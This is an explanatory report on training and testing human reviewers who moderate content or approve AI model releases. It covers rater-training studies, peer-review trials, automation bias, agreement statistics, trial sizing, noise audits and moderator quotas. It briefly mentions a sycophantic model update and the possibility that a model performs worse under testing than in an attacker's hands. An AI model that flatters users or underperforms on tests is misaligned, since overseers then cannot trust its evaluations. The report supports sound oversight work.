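*Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) tested the parts of a training course separately to see which ones improve ratings, using a more demanding control group than earlier researchers had used. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice increased the gain. The teaching content made raters agree with each other more, but didn't make them more accurate than the control group. A company with two hours for training should therefore probably spend most of that time on practice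 cases and feedback rather than a lecture on the policy. It should also be wary of a course that it has judged only by how much reviewers agree.

Reviewers may need more than written descriptions of each level. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* suggests that at least some specialist handlers who rate search dogs needed to see and discuss examples as well as read a list of benchmarks.

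### Weaker results among doctors

Frame-of-reference training has had weaker results in medical education, where examiners watch students treat real or simulated patients. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, found 20 studies, most of which used frame-of-reference methods to align examiners' scores. Some studies reported modest gains in accuracy or consistency, while others reported little change or stricter marking.

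In a 1980 study, 18 examiners scored videos of a neurological examination. They then received no training, 30 minutes of training, or the same 30 minutes plus two hours of group discussion. When they scored the same videos two months later, training had not significantly improved their agreement. In a 2008 study, untrained examiners gave higher marks than trained ones. Training may have helped examiners notice faults, or just made them harsher.

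Surgeons' ratings have also been hard to improve with training. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' stitching and knot-tying, and found no significant effect. *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes a trial in which 44 surgeons took either a short or an immersive version of the course. The immersive group matched the expert score 88% of the time, compared with 80% for the short-course group, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

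Experienced doctors may have more to unlearn. According to *The do’s, don’ts and don’t knows of direct observation of clinical skills*, observers often judge students by unwritten criteria picked up from their own training and practice, and rater training can reduce but not eliminate this problem. Many of the studies Thampy and colleagues reviewed were also small or poorly reported, so they may have missed real effects.

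Where training did help medical examiners, it seemed to help most with borderline performances. Trainers of content reviewers should therefore choose mostly close cases, since reviewers need little help with content that is clearly harmful or clearly harmless.

### Two trials that seem to disagree

Journal and grant reviewers do work closer to release review, because they look for reasons to reject a long document written by people who want approval. Two well-known trials appear at first to reach opposite conclusions.

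Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, recruited 609 reviewers from the medical journal BMJ. They took three published papers and planted nine major errors and five minor ones. Everyone reviewed the first paper. One group then attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package by post, and a control group got no training. Reviewers received the second paper two or three months later, and the third about six months after that.

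In *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015), 75 professors of public health matched four descriptions, such as "strong but has numerous minor weaknesses", to points on the nine-point scale that the US National Institutes of Health uses for grant proposals. Some of the professors had first watched an 11-minute video about the scale.

| | Journal reviewers | Grant reviewers |
|---|---|---|
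| Training | A day's workshop or a self-teaching package | An 11-minute video |
| Task | Find errors planted in a paper | Match four descriptions to scores |
| Delay before the test | Two to three months, then about six more | Almost none |
| Trained | 2.96 (workshop) or 3.14 (package) of 9 major errors | 74% correct |
| Untrained | 2.13 of 9 major errors | 35% correct |

The video's effect looks much larger than the workshop's, but the video's test was much easier. The four descriptions came word for word from the official scoring criteria, which the video had just explained, and the professors didn't review any proposals. They showed that they knew what a 5 meant, but they might still have missed a flaw that should have turned a 5 into a 7. Schroter and colleagues tested whether people could find unlabelled flaws in a paper months after the training.

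Knowing the scale is still useful. The experienced professors had served on an average of 19 grant panels and rated their familiarity with the scale at 4.5 out of 5, but they were no more accurate than the novices. Without the video, both groups rated the weaker proposals too generously. A release committee whose members think they know what "High capability" means could take a similar quiz in ten minutes.

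In the journal trial, the self-teaching package also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92% of reviewers with the package recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. On the third, the figures were 91% and 74%, even though most of the trained reviewers' measured advantage in finding errors had disappeared.

All three papers deserved rejection, so the reviewers who rejected them were right. But this also means the trial can't show whether training raised reviewers' sensitivity to errors or lowered their threshold for rejecting. Finding an extra error suggests some gain in sensitivity, but the lasting tendency to recommend rejection could equally have come from teaching reviewers to look for faults. Including a sound paper would have helped distinguish the two. Training release reviewers only on disasters would probably create the same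 ambiguity.

How much of the gain faded is also debatable. Schroter and colleagues found no significant difference between trained and untrained reviewers in the number of errors they found in the third paper, after adjusting for earlier scores and multiple comparisons. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors and untrained reviewers 2.7, apparently in that same paper, and treats this as low-certainty evidence of a slight improvement. Trained reviewers still missed almost two-thirds of the major errors.

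Cochrane concluded that training may do little or nothing for the quality of peer review. It found only very low-certainty evidence that a training video improved agreement between reviewers. Emailing reviewers to remind them of a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to the published papers.

More personal help hasn't done much better. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) paired new reviewers with an excellent senior colleague for their first three papers. Their later reviews were no better than those of reviewers who had received only written materials. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* describes a trial in a real funding round. Reviewers who got a report on their own scoring agreed with each other no more than those who got a general one. The researchers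 suspect that the individual reports were too simple.

Training may still help, because these courses mostly lacked the repeated practice with feedback on each attempt that McCusker and Hauenstein found effective. Referees also have no fixed rule to learn, whereas content reviewers usually do. But participants' enthusiasm doesn't show whether a course has worked. After the BMJ workshop, 81% of those asked expected their reviews to improve.

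### Training against bias

Teaching people a rating scale is easier than changing how they reason. A reviewer can fully understand a criterion and still look only for evidence that the model meets it.

Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tried to reduce this habit, known as confirmation bias, and five other biases. One of these was anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. Participants either watched an instructional video or played a computer game in which they made decisions and got personal feedback on their mistakes. The games reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by about 19% at both times. Practice with feedback again worked better, though here even watching a video had a lasting effect.

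Those tests used questions written to measure bias, so participants may have recognised what the researchers were after. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested training without that clue. They gave 290 graduate students a game designed to reduce confirmation bias. Some students happened to play it before working on a business case in their course, and others afterwards. Nobody told them that the two were connected. In the case, a racing team had to decide whether to compete despite a history of engine failures, a choice modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Students who had already played the game were less likely to choose to race.

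This study is about as close to a release decision as the research on bias gets. But it has the same weakness as the journal trial. Racing was not the right choice in any version of the case, so training that made students more timid would have produced the same verdicts. The students' written answers count against that explanation, because they suggest that trained students searched less one-sidedly for support.

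One of the training's designers helped run the field test, and independent tests are scarce. Hans Korteling and colleagues (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only a dozen studies of whether the effects of such training last or carry over to other kinds of task, and hardly any of those tested for carry-over.

For a company, setting the criteria before the results arrive is probably a better first step. In Ebersole's day-care experiment, committing to a method in advance removed the bias without any training. A game might still help with the parts of a decision that nobody can settle beforehand, such as how to interpret a tester's vague unease.

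### Training against over-reliance on automated advice

Many reviewers now see an automated assessment before they form their own. A content reviewer may see the filter's classification beside each message, and a release reviewer may read test results graded by another AI model. Letting reviewers experience the system's mistakes during training seems to work better than warning them that it can be wrong.

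In a small experiment reported in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), J. Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers told half of the participants that the aid might fail, and let the other half experience its failures during training. Those who had experienced failures checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly, but still less than they should have.

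Changing the task can also help. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested AI advice with 199 people and found that they over-relied on it less when the design made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. Adding an explanation to the advice was less effective. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses its review software based on staff preferences may choose a less effective design.

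Content reviewers could train on practice cases that include some wrong filter verdicts. The trainer asks reviewers for their own verdict before showing them the filter's, and afterwards shows them which of the filter's errors they accepted. The filter should be right about as often in training as it is in real work. If it's wrong half the time in training, reviewers will learn to ignore it.

None of this helps much if reviewers think their employer wants them to follow the AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) studied this problem in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They followed both systems equally often, so having a person in charge did not prevent the discrimination. Participants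 advised by the fair system made decisions with less gender bias, but their own prejudices still affected those decisions.

In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and said they needed guidance on when to override the system. This is partly a training problem, since some of them may not have noticed the pattern in the advice, but it is also a problem of instructions and incentives. A loan officer who notices the pattern has little reason to intervene if she believes the bank wants cautious lending and consistent use of its software. Her employer has to tell her in writing that discrimination is a valid reason to override the advice, and not penalise her for the extra time.

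The same goes for AI approvals. European law will soon require people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be able to avoid relying on them too much, but they won't get permission to disagree from a course on automation bias. Someone who approves content filters should know who will support her if she rejects an automated test report that everyone else has accepted.

### Adapting the sequence to release reviewers

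Release reviewers can't practise on 60 reference cases in an afternoon, because each case takes hours to read and the right verdict is often unknown. The adaptation below borrows what looked most useful in the other fields. It is untested, since nobody seems to have run a trial of training for people who approve AI models.

Trainers can use past launches as cases. They give each reviewer the documents that a committee had before a launch, without saying what happened next. They need to disguise famous cases, since anyone in the field would recognise the sycophantic GPT-4o update from its test results. A new product name and slightly different numbers might be enough. Reviewers read the file alone, write down a verdict and how sure they are, and list the evidence they would still want.

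Trainers would do better to test members with flaws planted in the file, as Schroter and colleagues did with their papers, than to use the hidden outcome as the answer key. Planted flaws have a settled answer, whereas a careless committee can reach the right verdict by luck, and some faults can't be foreseen even with care. One file might include a filter score from an earlier version of the model, and another might leave out the failed runs. The trainer counts the flaws each member finds and the groundless complaints each one makes. The group then discusses the verdict and learns what happened only at the end.

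About half of the files should describe launches that deserved approval. Otherwise members will learn that the answer in training is always "no", and may carry that into real decisions or, more likely, dismiss the exercise as unrealistic. Four files a year would be a modest burden. It also makes sense to hold one session shortly before an expected launch, because the BMJ reviewers' gains seemed to fade quickly.

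Members also need practice in objecting. In one exercise, the trainer privately gives a member a troubling fact, such as a remark from two testers that the model "gives up arguing too fast". The chair, playing an executive, mentions that the launch is on Thursday. The member has to name the criterion that the fact affects and say what evidence would settle the matter, and the chair has to answer the objection without using the launch date as an argument. The trainer should be someone who doesn't manage any of the participants.

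Practicing objections in an exercise could make objecting less awkward, and it would show whether everyone knows the procedure. It can't protect a member whose reappointment depends on the people she contradicts. If members object freely in the exercise but never in real meetings, the company has learned that the problem is authority and incentives, which training won't solve.

Technical and non-technical members should start with different lessons. *Community members’ experiences training as medical journal reviewers* describes training that could be adapted for people without a scientific background. Members of the public attended six weekly 90-minute sessions on subjects such as how researchers recruit participants and how to read tables and figures. They practised on manuscripts and got comments on their reviews. An AI version could cover what a filter's recall doesn't measure, why a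 model might perform worse in a test than when an attacker uses it, and how to ask for numbers missing from a report.

Technical members already know most of this. They may need more training on the company's definitions of harm and on how people outside the company will use the model. They should also take the quiz on the written criteria, since years of experience didn't help the professors use the grant scale.

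The two groups should then practise together. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a funder that added patients and other stakeholders to its scientific panels in a second phase of review. Of the 25 proposals with the best final scores, only 13 had been in the top 25 after the first phase. The added reviewers seemed to score more severely than the scientists, and agreement appeared to improve after discussion. Participants worried about the added reviewers' technical knowledge, and some saw a "hierarchy" among reviewers, so agreement could have improved because patients deferred to the scientists. Having reviewers write down their ratings before the discussion would show who changed their ratings, and in which direction.

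### When to rewrite the rule instead

Training can't fix a rule that doesn't tell reviewers how to decide. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* describes a manual for physicians who check the quality of other doctors' reports. Its developers tested it, revised it and trained the physicians who would use it, but the physicians still reached only fair agreement on the main question. They thought more practice together would help, and perhaps it would. But since agreement was only fair after that much preparation, the question itself may be flawed.

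The pattern of mistakes in training is the best guide to whether the reviewers need more training or the material needs fixing. Suppose ten reviewers each judge 20 reference cases and make 40 mistakes in total. If two reviewers made 28 of the mistakes, spread over many cases, those two need more training. If 28 of the mistakes were on the same three cases, nearly everyone got those cases wrong, and the company should check whether the rule, the examples or its own settled answers are at fault.

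The discussion after each round provides a second check. If reviewers can defend a "wrong" verdict from the text of the rule, the company should change the text and use the disputed case as an example, because teaching them the "right" verdict would leave the same sentence to confuse the next group of recruits.

With better tools, reviewers sometimes don't have to remember the rule. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested an online tool based on a standard checklist for reports of randomised trials. Early-career researchers trained to use it spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual review process did. Because they had both training and a tool, it is unclear which mattered more, but emailing reviewers reminders about checklists had achieved very little. A form that requires release reviewers to enter the version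 of the model tested before continuing would probably prevent more mistakes than a lecture on checking version numbers.

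## Testing whether instructions and training improve decisions

To find out whether a new rule or course improves decisions, a company has to compare the decisions of people who received it with those of similar people who didn't. People usually like new instructions, so their approval is weak evidence that the instructions work. In the claim-matching experiment described earlier, workers who got extra examples felt much more confident but were barely more accurate.

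A company can test new instructions or training for content reviewers with an ordinary randomised trial. It chooses an outcome, builds a set of cases, agrees on the correct answers, assigns reviewers at random to the old or new version, analyses the results and decides what to do. A release committee has too few members and makes too few decisions for a trial, so the company has to use other methods, which give weaker evidence.

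### The outcome and the cases

The company should choose one main outcome before the trial starts. If it measures ten unrelated outcomes and the new instructions have no effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a "statistically significant" difference at the usual 5% level.

The company should report reviewers' accuracy on cases with settled answers, the share of violations they catch, and the share of permitted messages they flag. Accuracy alone counts misses and false alarms equally, even when one does more harm than the other. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* gives the example of pill dispensing, where a false alarm may be a minor disruption while a miss could mean that a patient gets the wrong pills. The company should also record the time per decision, since reviewers can't use a rule that takes twice as long as their shift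 allows.

If violations make up 2% of ordinary traffic, a random set of 50 messages will contain one on average. The test set therefore needs extra violations and extra borderline messages. It shouldn't contain any example that appears in either version of the instructions.

Platforms often have reference cases already. Policy teams typically begin by labelling several hundred representative examples, according to research summarised in PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos*. For a trial, though, people who didn't write the new instructions should decide the right answer to each case, because the writers would mark as correct whatever they meant their wording to produce.

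A trial comparing two versions of the instructions should leave out cases on which the policy itself has changed, because it can only test which version explains the same policy better. If version 5 of a rule forbids something that version 4 allowed, and the reference answers follow version 5, reviewers with version 4 will lose marks for applying their instructions correctly.

Some cases also have two acceptable answers. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who both work at Reddit, sort the site's moderation decisions into three levels. A decision is robustly defensible if a rule clearly authorises it, plausibly defensible if the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it, and otherwise indefensible. In a sample weighted towards contested cases, an AI system disagreed with the human moderators 6,760 times. An ordinary accuracy score would have counted all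 of these disagreements as mistakes by the system, but a second AI model that audited them classed 80.6% of the system's decisions as defensible under the written rules.

The auditor may have been too generous, so 80.6% is not a reliable estimate. The headline comparison is also a bit unfair, because O'Herlihy and Català compare the share of all decisions that were defensible (87 to 92%) with an F1 score (46 to 54%), which combines precision and recall and doesn't count correctly approved posts. When most posts are harmless, those two numbers would differ even if the rules were perfectly clear.

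The three levels are still useful for a trial. The company can accept either answer on cases its experts consider ambiguous, and report the number of such cases. Better instructions may reduce that number. When O'Herlihy and Català had the auditor check the same 37,286 decisions under three versions of the community rules, more specific rules cut the share of ambiguous cases by 10.8 percentage points.

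### Agreement corrected for chance

If nobody can establish which decisions are correct, the company can at least measure how often reviewers agree, for example by having two of them review the same 200 messages.

| | Farid flags | Farid clears |
|---|---|---|
| Emma flags | 10 | 10 |
| Emma clears | 10 | 170 |

They agree on 180 messages, or 90%. But most messages are harmless, so two people who cleared nearly everything without reading it would agree often too. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction for this, is

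κ = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*)

where *Po* is the observed agreement and *Pe* is the agreement expected by chance. Emma and Farid each flag 10% of messages. If they did so at random, they would both flag 1% of messages and both clear 81%, so *Pe* is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

In other words, they achieved 44% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A plainer reason to worry is that they agreed on only ten of the 30 messages in the table that at least one of them flagged.

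Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If Emma and Farid had both flagged 90 messages, both cleared 90 and split on the same 20, their raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. If kappa rises from one year's test to the next, a company can't conclude that reviewers have improved unless the two tests had a similar mix of cases.

Statisticians also disagree about what "chance" means. One definition in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* treats chance as each person tossing a fair coin, which would raise the result for the original 200 messages from 0.44 to 0.80. An alternative by the statistician Kilem Gwet gives 0.88. Gwet's approach has become popular as criticism of Cohen's has grown, according to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model*. All three numbers are correct calculations from the same table, so a manager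 who chooses the statistic afterwards can report agreement as low as 0.44 or as high as 0.88. The company should name the statistic beforehand and publish the table.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers. For more than two, the company can use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is the better choice when twelve reviewers each see a different part of the case set, because it allows for missing ratings. It also suits a scale from 1 to 5, because it can treat a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 3 against a 4. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends Fleiss' kappa to items that belong to several categories at once, such as a post that contains both harassment and threats.

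Ariel and Laban used alpha to measure agreement among six raters of AI advice: themselves, two outsiders and two AI models. The outsiders' agreement on whether comfort had displaced practical help was 0.79, by a version of kappa for ordered scales. Alpha for all six raters was 0.65. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, but the AI models probably account for much of the drop, because their agreement with the outsiders was only 0.49.

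### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Ariel and Laban also warn that two people who wrote a rating scale together will agree when using it "almost by construction", so they put more weight on the outsiders' scores.

Reviewers can share a mistake because they read the same misleading example, took the same course, or asked the same colleague. A high kappa, which measures agreement between reviewers, therefore doesn't show that their decisions are correct. For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former moderators who worked on Facebook posts for a contractor, Cognizant, in Phoenix. During breaking news, moderators there would try to reach a consensus on whether an image broke the rules. Sometimes they reached the wrong one, and managers had to walk round the office correcting it.

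Reddit's figures include a version of this problem. In about 6% of decisions, the AI system and the human moderator agreed on a verdict that the auditor considered indefensible under the written rules. The auditor will have been wrong about some of these verdicts. But no measure of agreement could have identified any of them, so a company that relies on agreement should still have someone check a sample of unanimous verdicts against the rules.

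### Assigning reviewers at random

The company should assign each reviewer, rather than each message, to the old or new instructions, because a reviewer who has read the new version can't forget it for the next message. A computer should assign them. If managers choose, they may give the new version to their keenest staff, and if reviewers volunteer, the group with the new version will contain the people who like training.

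Both groups need the same amount of time and practice. If one group spends a morning on version 5 of the instructions while the other keeps working, any difference between them might come from the morning away from work rather than the wording. The control group can spend its morning on version 4. Neither group needs to know which version is new.

If reviewers sit together and are likely to discuss the new rule, the company can randomise whole teams instead of individuals, for example by giving half the teams the rule this month and the rest next month. The test then needs more reviewers, because teammates tend to make similar decisions.

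The test conditions should also match the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists short viewing times and poorly designed screens among the reasons overseers fail to notice signs of a problem. If reviewers normally get 20 seconds per message, a trial that allows two minutes would provide little evidence of how well they decide on the job.

### How many reviewers a trial needs

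Suppose reviewers now get 80% of cases right and the company hopes to raise this to 88%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size if it is real (a "power" of 80%), with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.80 and *p*₂ is 0.88. This comes to about 326.

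But decisions by one person aren't independent. A careless reviewer will be careless many times, so 50 decisions from her carry less information than one decision each from 50 people. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much of the variation in results comes from differences between reviewers. If each makes *m* decisions, the company has to multiply *n* by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With 50 decisions each and ρ = 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. Each group then needs about 1,120 decisions, which means 23 reviewers.

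| Decisions per reviewer | Decisions needed per group | Reviewers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 470 | 48 |
| 50 | about 1,120 | 23 |
| 200 | about 3,570 | 18 |

Increasing the number of messages each reviewer reads from 50 to 200 reduces the number of reviewers needed by only five per group. The company would need at least 17 reviewers per group however many messages each one read. If ρ is 0.10 instead of 0.05, a trial with 50 messages per reviewer would require 39 reviewers per group, and a company may not know ρ until it has run a trial.

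Detecting smaller improvements requires far larger trials. To detect a rise from 80% to 84%, each group would need about 100 reviewers. Most companies approving a specialised filter won't have that many, and a trial with ten people in each group could easily miss a worthwhile improvement. If such a trial finds no significant difference, the company should treat the result as inconclusive. The confidence interval will show how uncertain it is.

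A common error is to analyse 1,150 decisions by 23 reviewers as if each came from a different person. The confidence interval would then be little more than half as wide as it should be. The simplest valid analysis gives each reviewer one score and compares the scores of the two groups. It should count everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if they skipped the course, because some staff will also skip it in practice.

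Cases are a sample too, so if everyone judges the same 50 messages, the new instructions may just happen to suit those 50. It's better to draw many sets from a larger pool and give each set to one reviewer from each group.

AI judges offer a cheap way to identify bad drafts of instructions before a trial with people. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared AI judgements of 236 chatbot answers with human labels. One AI judge agreed with the human labels on 206 answers when given a general safety instruction, 205 when given a detailed specification of the relevant rule, and 225 when given criteria written for each question. The detailed specification didn't improve the judge's accuracy, which is useful to know before giving 46 people similar instructions. People might respond differently, however, and nobody can write separate criteria for each of the thousands of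 new messages a reviewer sees.

### Better judgement or more strictness

If a trial reports only accuracy, readers can mistake strictness for skill. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study people who look for errors in an AI system's outputs. They separate overseers' sensitivity from their response bias, or decision threshold. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but a trial of instructions needs to measure the two separately.

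Suppose reviewers with the old instructions catch 70% of violations and flag 10% of permitted messages. The company tries two new versions.

| | Violations caught | Permitted messages flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 70% | 10% | 1.8 |
| Version A | 82% | 19% | 1.8 |
| Version B | 82% | 10% | 2.2 |

Version A only made reviewers stricter, while version B made them better at telling violations from permitted messages. If two-thirds of the test cases were violations, version A would still raise accuracy on the test from 77% to 82%. If the test contained no permitted messages, A and B would look identical.

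Version A isn't necessarily worse than the old instructions, since the company may want stricter reviewers if it had been missing too many violations. But it could probably have made reviewers stricter with one sentence about which mistake is worse, without paying for a new manual.

Langer and colleagues suggest that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity (d′) and response bias. So if d′ doesn't change in a trial, the cause may be something other than the instructions. For example, reviewers may be short of time, or the screen may not show the message that a post replies to. Langer and colleagues also point out that anyone measuring how well people detect unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness.

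A reviewer who catches all 25 violations in a test has a hit rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. To avoid this, analysts usually add half a case to the hits and half to the misses, so that 25 out of 25 becomes 25.5 out of 26. They adjust the false-alarm rate in the same way.

### A worked report

The report below describes an invented trial of version 5 of a biology rule. Forty-eight reviewers, 24 in each group, each judged 50 messages, half of which were violations. The intervals assume an intraclass correlation of 0.05.

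| | Version 4 | Version 5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions (main outcome) | 80% | 88% | +8 points (3 to 13) |
| Violations caught | 76% | 90% | +14 points (8 to 20) |
| Permitted messages flagged | 16% | 14% | −2 points (−8 to +4) |
| d′ | 1.7 | 2.4 | +0.7 |
| Seconds per message | 41 | 52 | +11 |

> Before the trial, we decided to adopt version 5 if it raised accuracy and if we could rule out an increase of more than 5 points in wrongly flagged messages. It met both conditions. Reviewers became better at recognising violations, and we found no sign that they had merely become stricter. They took about 25% longer per message. We will adopt version 5, allow for the extra time, and test both groups again on new messages in eight weeks.

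The decision is easy to check because the company wrote the conditions first, but anyone planning staffing needs to convert the percentages into message counts. If 2% of live messages are violations, then out of 1,000 messages reviewers would catch 18 of 20 violations instead of 15, and would wrongly flag 137 permitted messages instead of 157. Wrong flags should be much less common in live traffic because the test deliberately used difficult messages, but the company would have to sample that traffic to confirm this.

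The promised retest also matters because any gains may fade. Reviewers of scientific papers lost most of their measured advantage in finding errors within months of training. To retest everyone after eight weeks, the company has to keep the control group on version 4 until then, which will be unpopular if version 5 is clearly better.

### Noise audits

A release committee can't run this trial, but it can use a noise audit to find out whether its decisions depend on which members attend. Several people judge the same realistic cases separately, and someone measures how much their judgements vary. The cases don't need agreed correct answers. The method comes from the same research on "noise" as Kahneman's mediating assessments protocol.

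Suppose three release reviewers read four old files. For each file, each reviewer writes down how sure they are, from 0 to 100%, that the release would be safe.

| | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | File 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 95 | 80 | 70 | 55 | 75 |
| Hugo | 85 | 55 | 75 | 45 | 65 |
| Ines | 75 | 75 | 35 | 35 | 55 |

If the committee approves anything at 70% or above, all three reviewers would approve file 1 and refuse file 4. If only one reviewer judged each file, the verdicts on files 2 and 3 would depend on which reviewer it was.

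Some of the variation comes from the reviewers' general levels of confidence. Grace, for example, is 20 points more confident than Ines on average. The rest comes from their patterns, meaning how each reviewer's confidence varies from file to file. Ines is typically the most cautious of the three, but she is far more confident than Hugo on file 2 and far less confident than him on file 3. The average variance within a file is 142, of which 67 comes from general levels and 75 from patterns.

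The split is useful because the remedies differ. Grace and Ines may need a shared standard of proof, perhaps a number. Hugo and Ines need to talk about files 2 and 3, because one of them is probably using a criterion that the other isn't. Hugo may distrust any filter that outsiders haven't tested, and the committee could then adopt or reject that criterion as a written rule.

A fuller audit would use more than four files and give each person one of them again some months later, with the names changed, to see how consistent their judgments are. The committee could repeat the audit after introducing new instructions, but lower noise alone wouldn't show that decisions had improved, since all three reviewers might have become equally overconfident.

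### Planted faults

The planted faults suggested for training can also measure how well a committee notices problems, but the statistics are weak.

Suppose the committee finds 8 of 10 planted faults. The 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from roughly 49% to 94%, so the committee may catch nearly all faults or miss about half of them. A test this small also provides little evidence of whether a new form or course helps. If the committee found 5 of 10 faults before the course and 8 of 10 afterwards, a difference at least that large would occur about 35% of the time even if its true detection rate had not changed.

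With 40 faults and the same success rate, the interval narrows to about 65 to 90%. Testing a committee on 40 faults would take four years at four practice files a year with two or three faults in each, and the members would have changed by then. Results for faults in the same file also aren't independent, because a tired committee may miss them all. Several companies could pool their results if they used similar files, but this would measure committees in general rather than any one committee.

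As in training, the organiser should also include some files without faults and count groundless objections.

Planted faults can help estimate roughly how many genuine faults the committee missed. If it finds 8 of 10 planted faults and 12 genuine ones, and both kinds are equally hard to find, the file probably contained about 15 genuine faults, of which the committee missed three. Given the interval above, it could have missed anywhere from one to 12. The estimate is likely to be too low, because genuine faults are probably harder to find than planted ones, which someone had to think of first.

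Most companies would be wiser to plant faults in practice files than in the file for a real release. Members will read a real file more carefully than an exercise, but a false number left in it could affect the actual decision. If a company does use a real file, a person outside the release team should keep a list of the changes and restore the true figures before anyone votes.

### What accuracy scores do to reviewers

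A trial measures reviewers once, but reviewers change how they work when a company measures them every week and can dismiss them for a low score.

Newton reported that Facebook told its contractors to put "accuracy" above every other measure. Each week, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of a moderator's roughly 1,500 decisions for audit. A second Cognizant employee reviewed them, and Facebook's own staff checked some of the auditor's decisions. The accuracy target was 95%, and the site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. One moderator, Miguel, complained that "accuracy is only judged by agreement." He pointed out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would count as correct.

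This system rewards moderators for predicting the auditor's answer, even when they think the auditor has misread the rule. Newton didn't measure whether moderators learned to do this, but he found that they worked hard at changing auditors' minds. They appealed against errors to "get the point back". They weren't supposed to lobby auditors in person, but two former auditors said it happened regularly, and one of them began carrying a gun after moderators threatened him in the car park. Managers discouraged staff from sending difficult questions to Facebook, so a team leader once made up a rule about images of choking instead.

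These accounts come from pseudonymous employees at one site. A Facebook spokeswoman said they didn't reflect the daily experience of most of its contractors. Five workers whom Newton interviewed in front of their boss were much happier.

The arithmetic of the score is harder to dispute. With 55 audited decisions, three disagreements put a moderator below 95%.

| True rate of agreement with auditors | Weeks below the 95% target |
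|---|---|
| 98% | 10% |
| 95% | 52% |
| 92% | 83% |

A moderator who agrees with auditors 98% of the time would still miss the target in about five weeks a year by chance. In those weeks, arguing with the auditor would improve the score more reliably than working more carefully. Four months after Newton's report, SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019) relayed a second investigation by The Verge, in which Cognizant's Tampa site had a target of 98% that many workers apparently couldn't meet.

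Later research suggests that the pressure persists. For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India. These moderators typically had to review around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds for each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). Their employers also expected at least 95% accuracy.

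The researchers watched some of the moderators work over a shared screen. One moderator's software needed four steps to make a post less visible but only two to remove it, so she left posts flagged for reduced visibility to somebody else. Another removed tool-highlighted words without reading the context, as her supervisor had told her to. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), the researchers' summary, adds that moderators reduce long guidelines to a short list of obvious violations that they can remember.

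A company could run a careful trial showing that version 5 of its instructions improves decisions, and then have its staff replace it with ten remembered rules because the quota leaves no time for more. Chatterjee and colleagues didn't compare moderators under different targets, so they can't say how much worse the targets make decisions. Their interviews also cover speed, job insecurity and accuracy scores together, and it would be hard to separate their effects.

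Frequent changes to the standards make the problem worse. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* quotes a moderator in Colombia who said that managers "punish us for not meeting the quality standard, which changes every month". The union campaigns for these workers, so it has reason to choose the most striking complaints. If this one is accurate, the monthly changes would make it impossible to tell whether anyone was improving.

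### Safeguards for scoring reviewers

Auditors should give their own verdict before they see the reviewer's. Otherwise they may accept any verdict that looks reasonable, which would inflate the agreement rate. The company should also have two auditors judge some of the same messages. If the auditors agree with each other only 93% of the time, a reviewer who is as good as they are will score about 93%, so good judgement alone would not be enough to meet a 95% target.

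Some of the audited messages should be reference cases, because reviewers can't raise their scores on those by guessing what a particular auditor thinks. Reference cases have to look like ordinary work so that reviewers can't recognise them.

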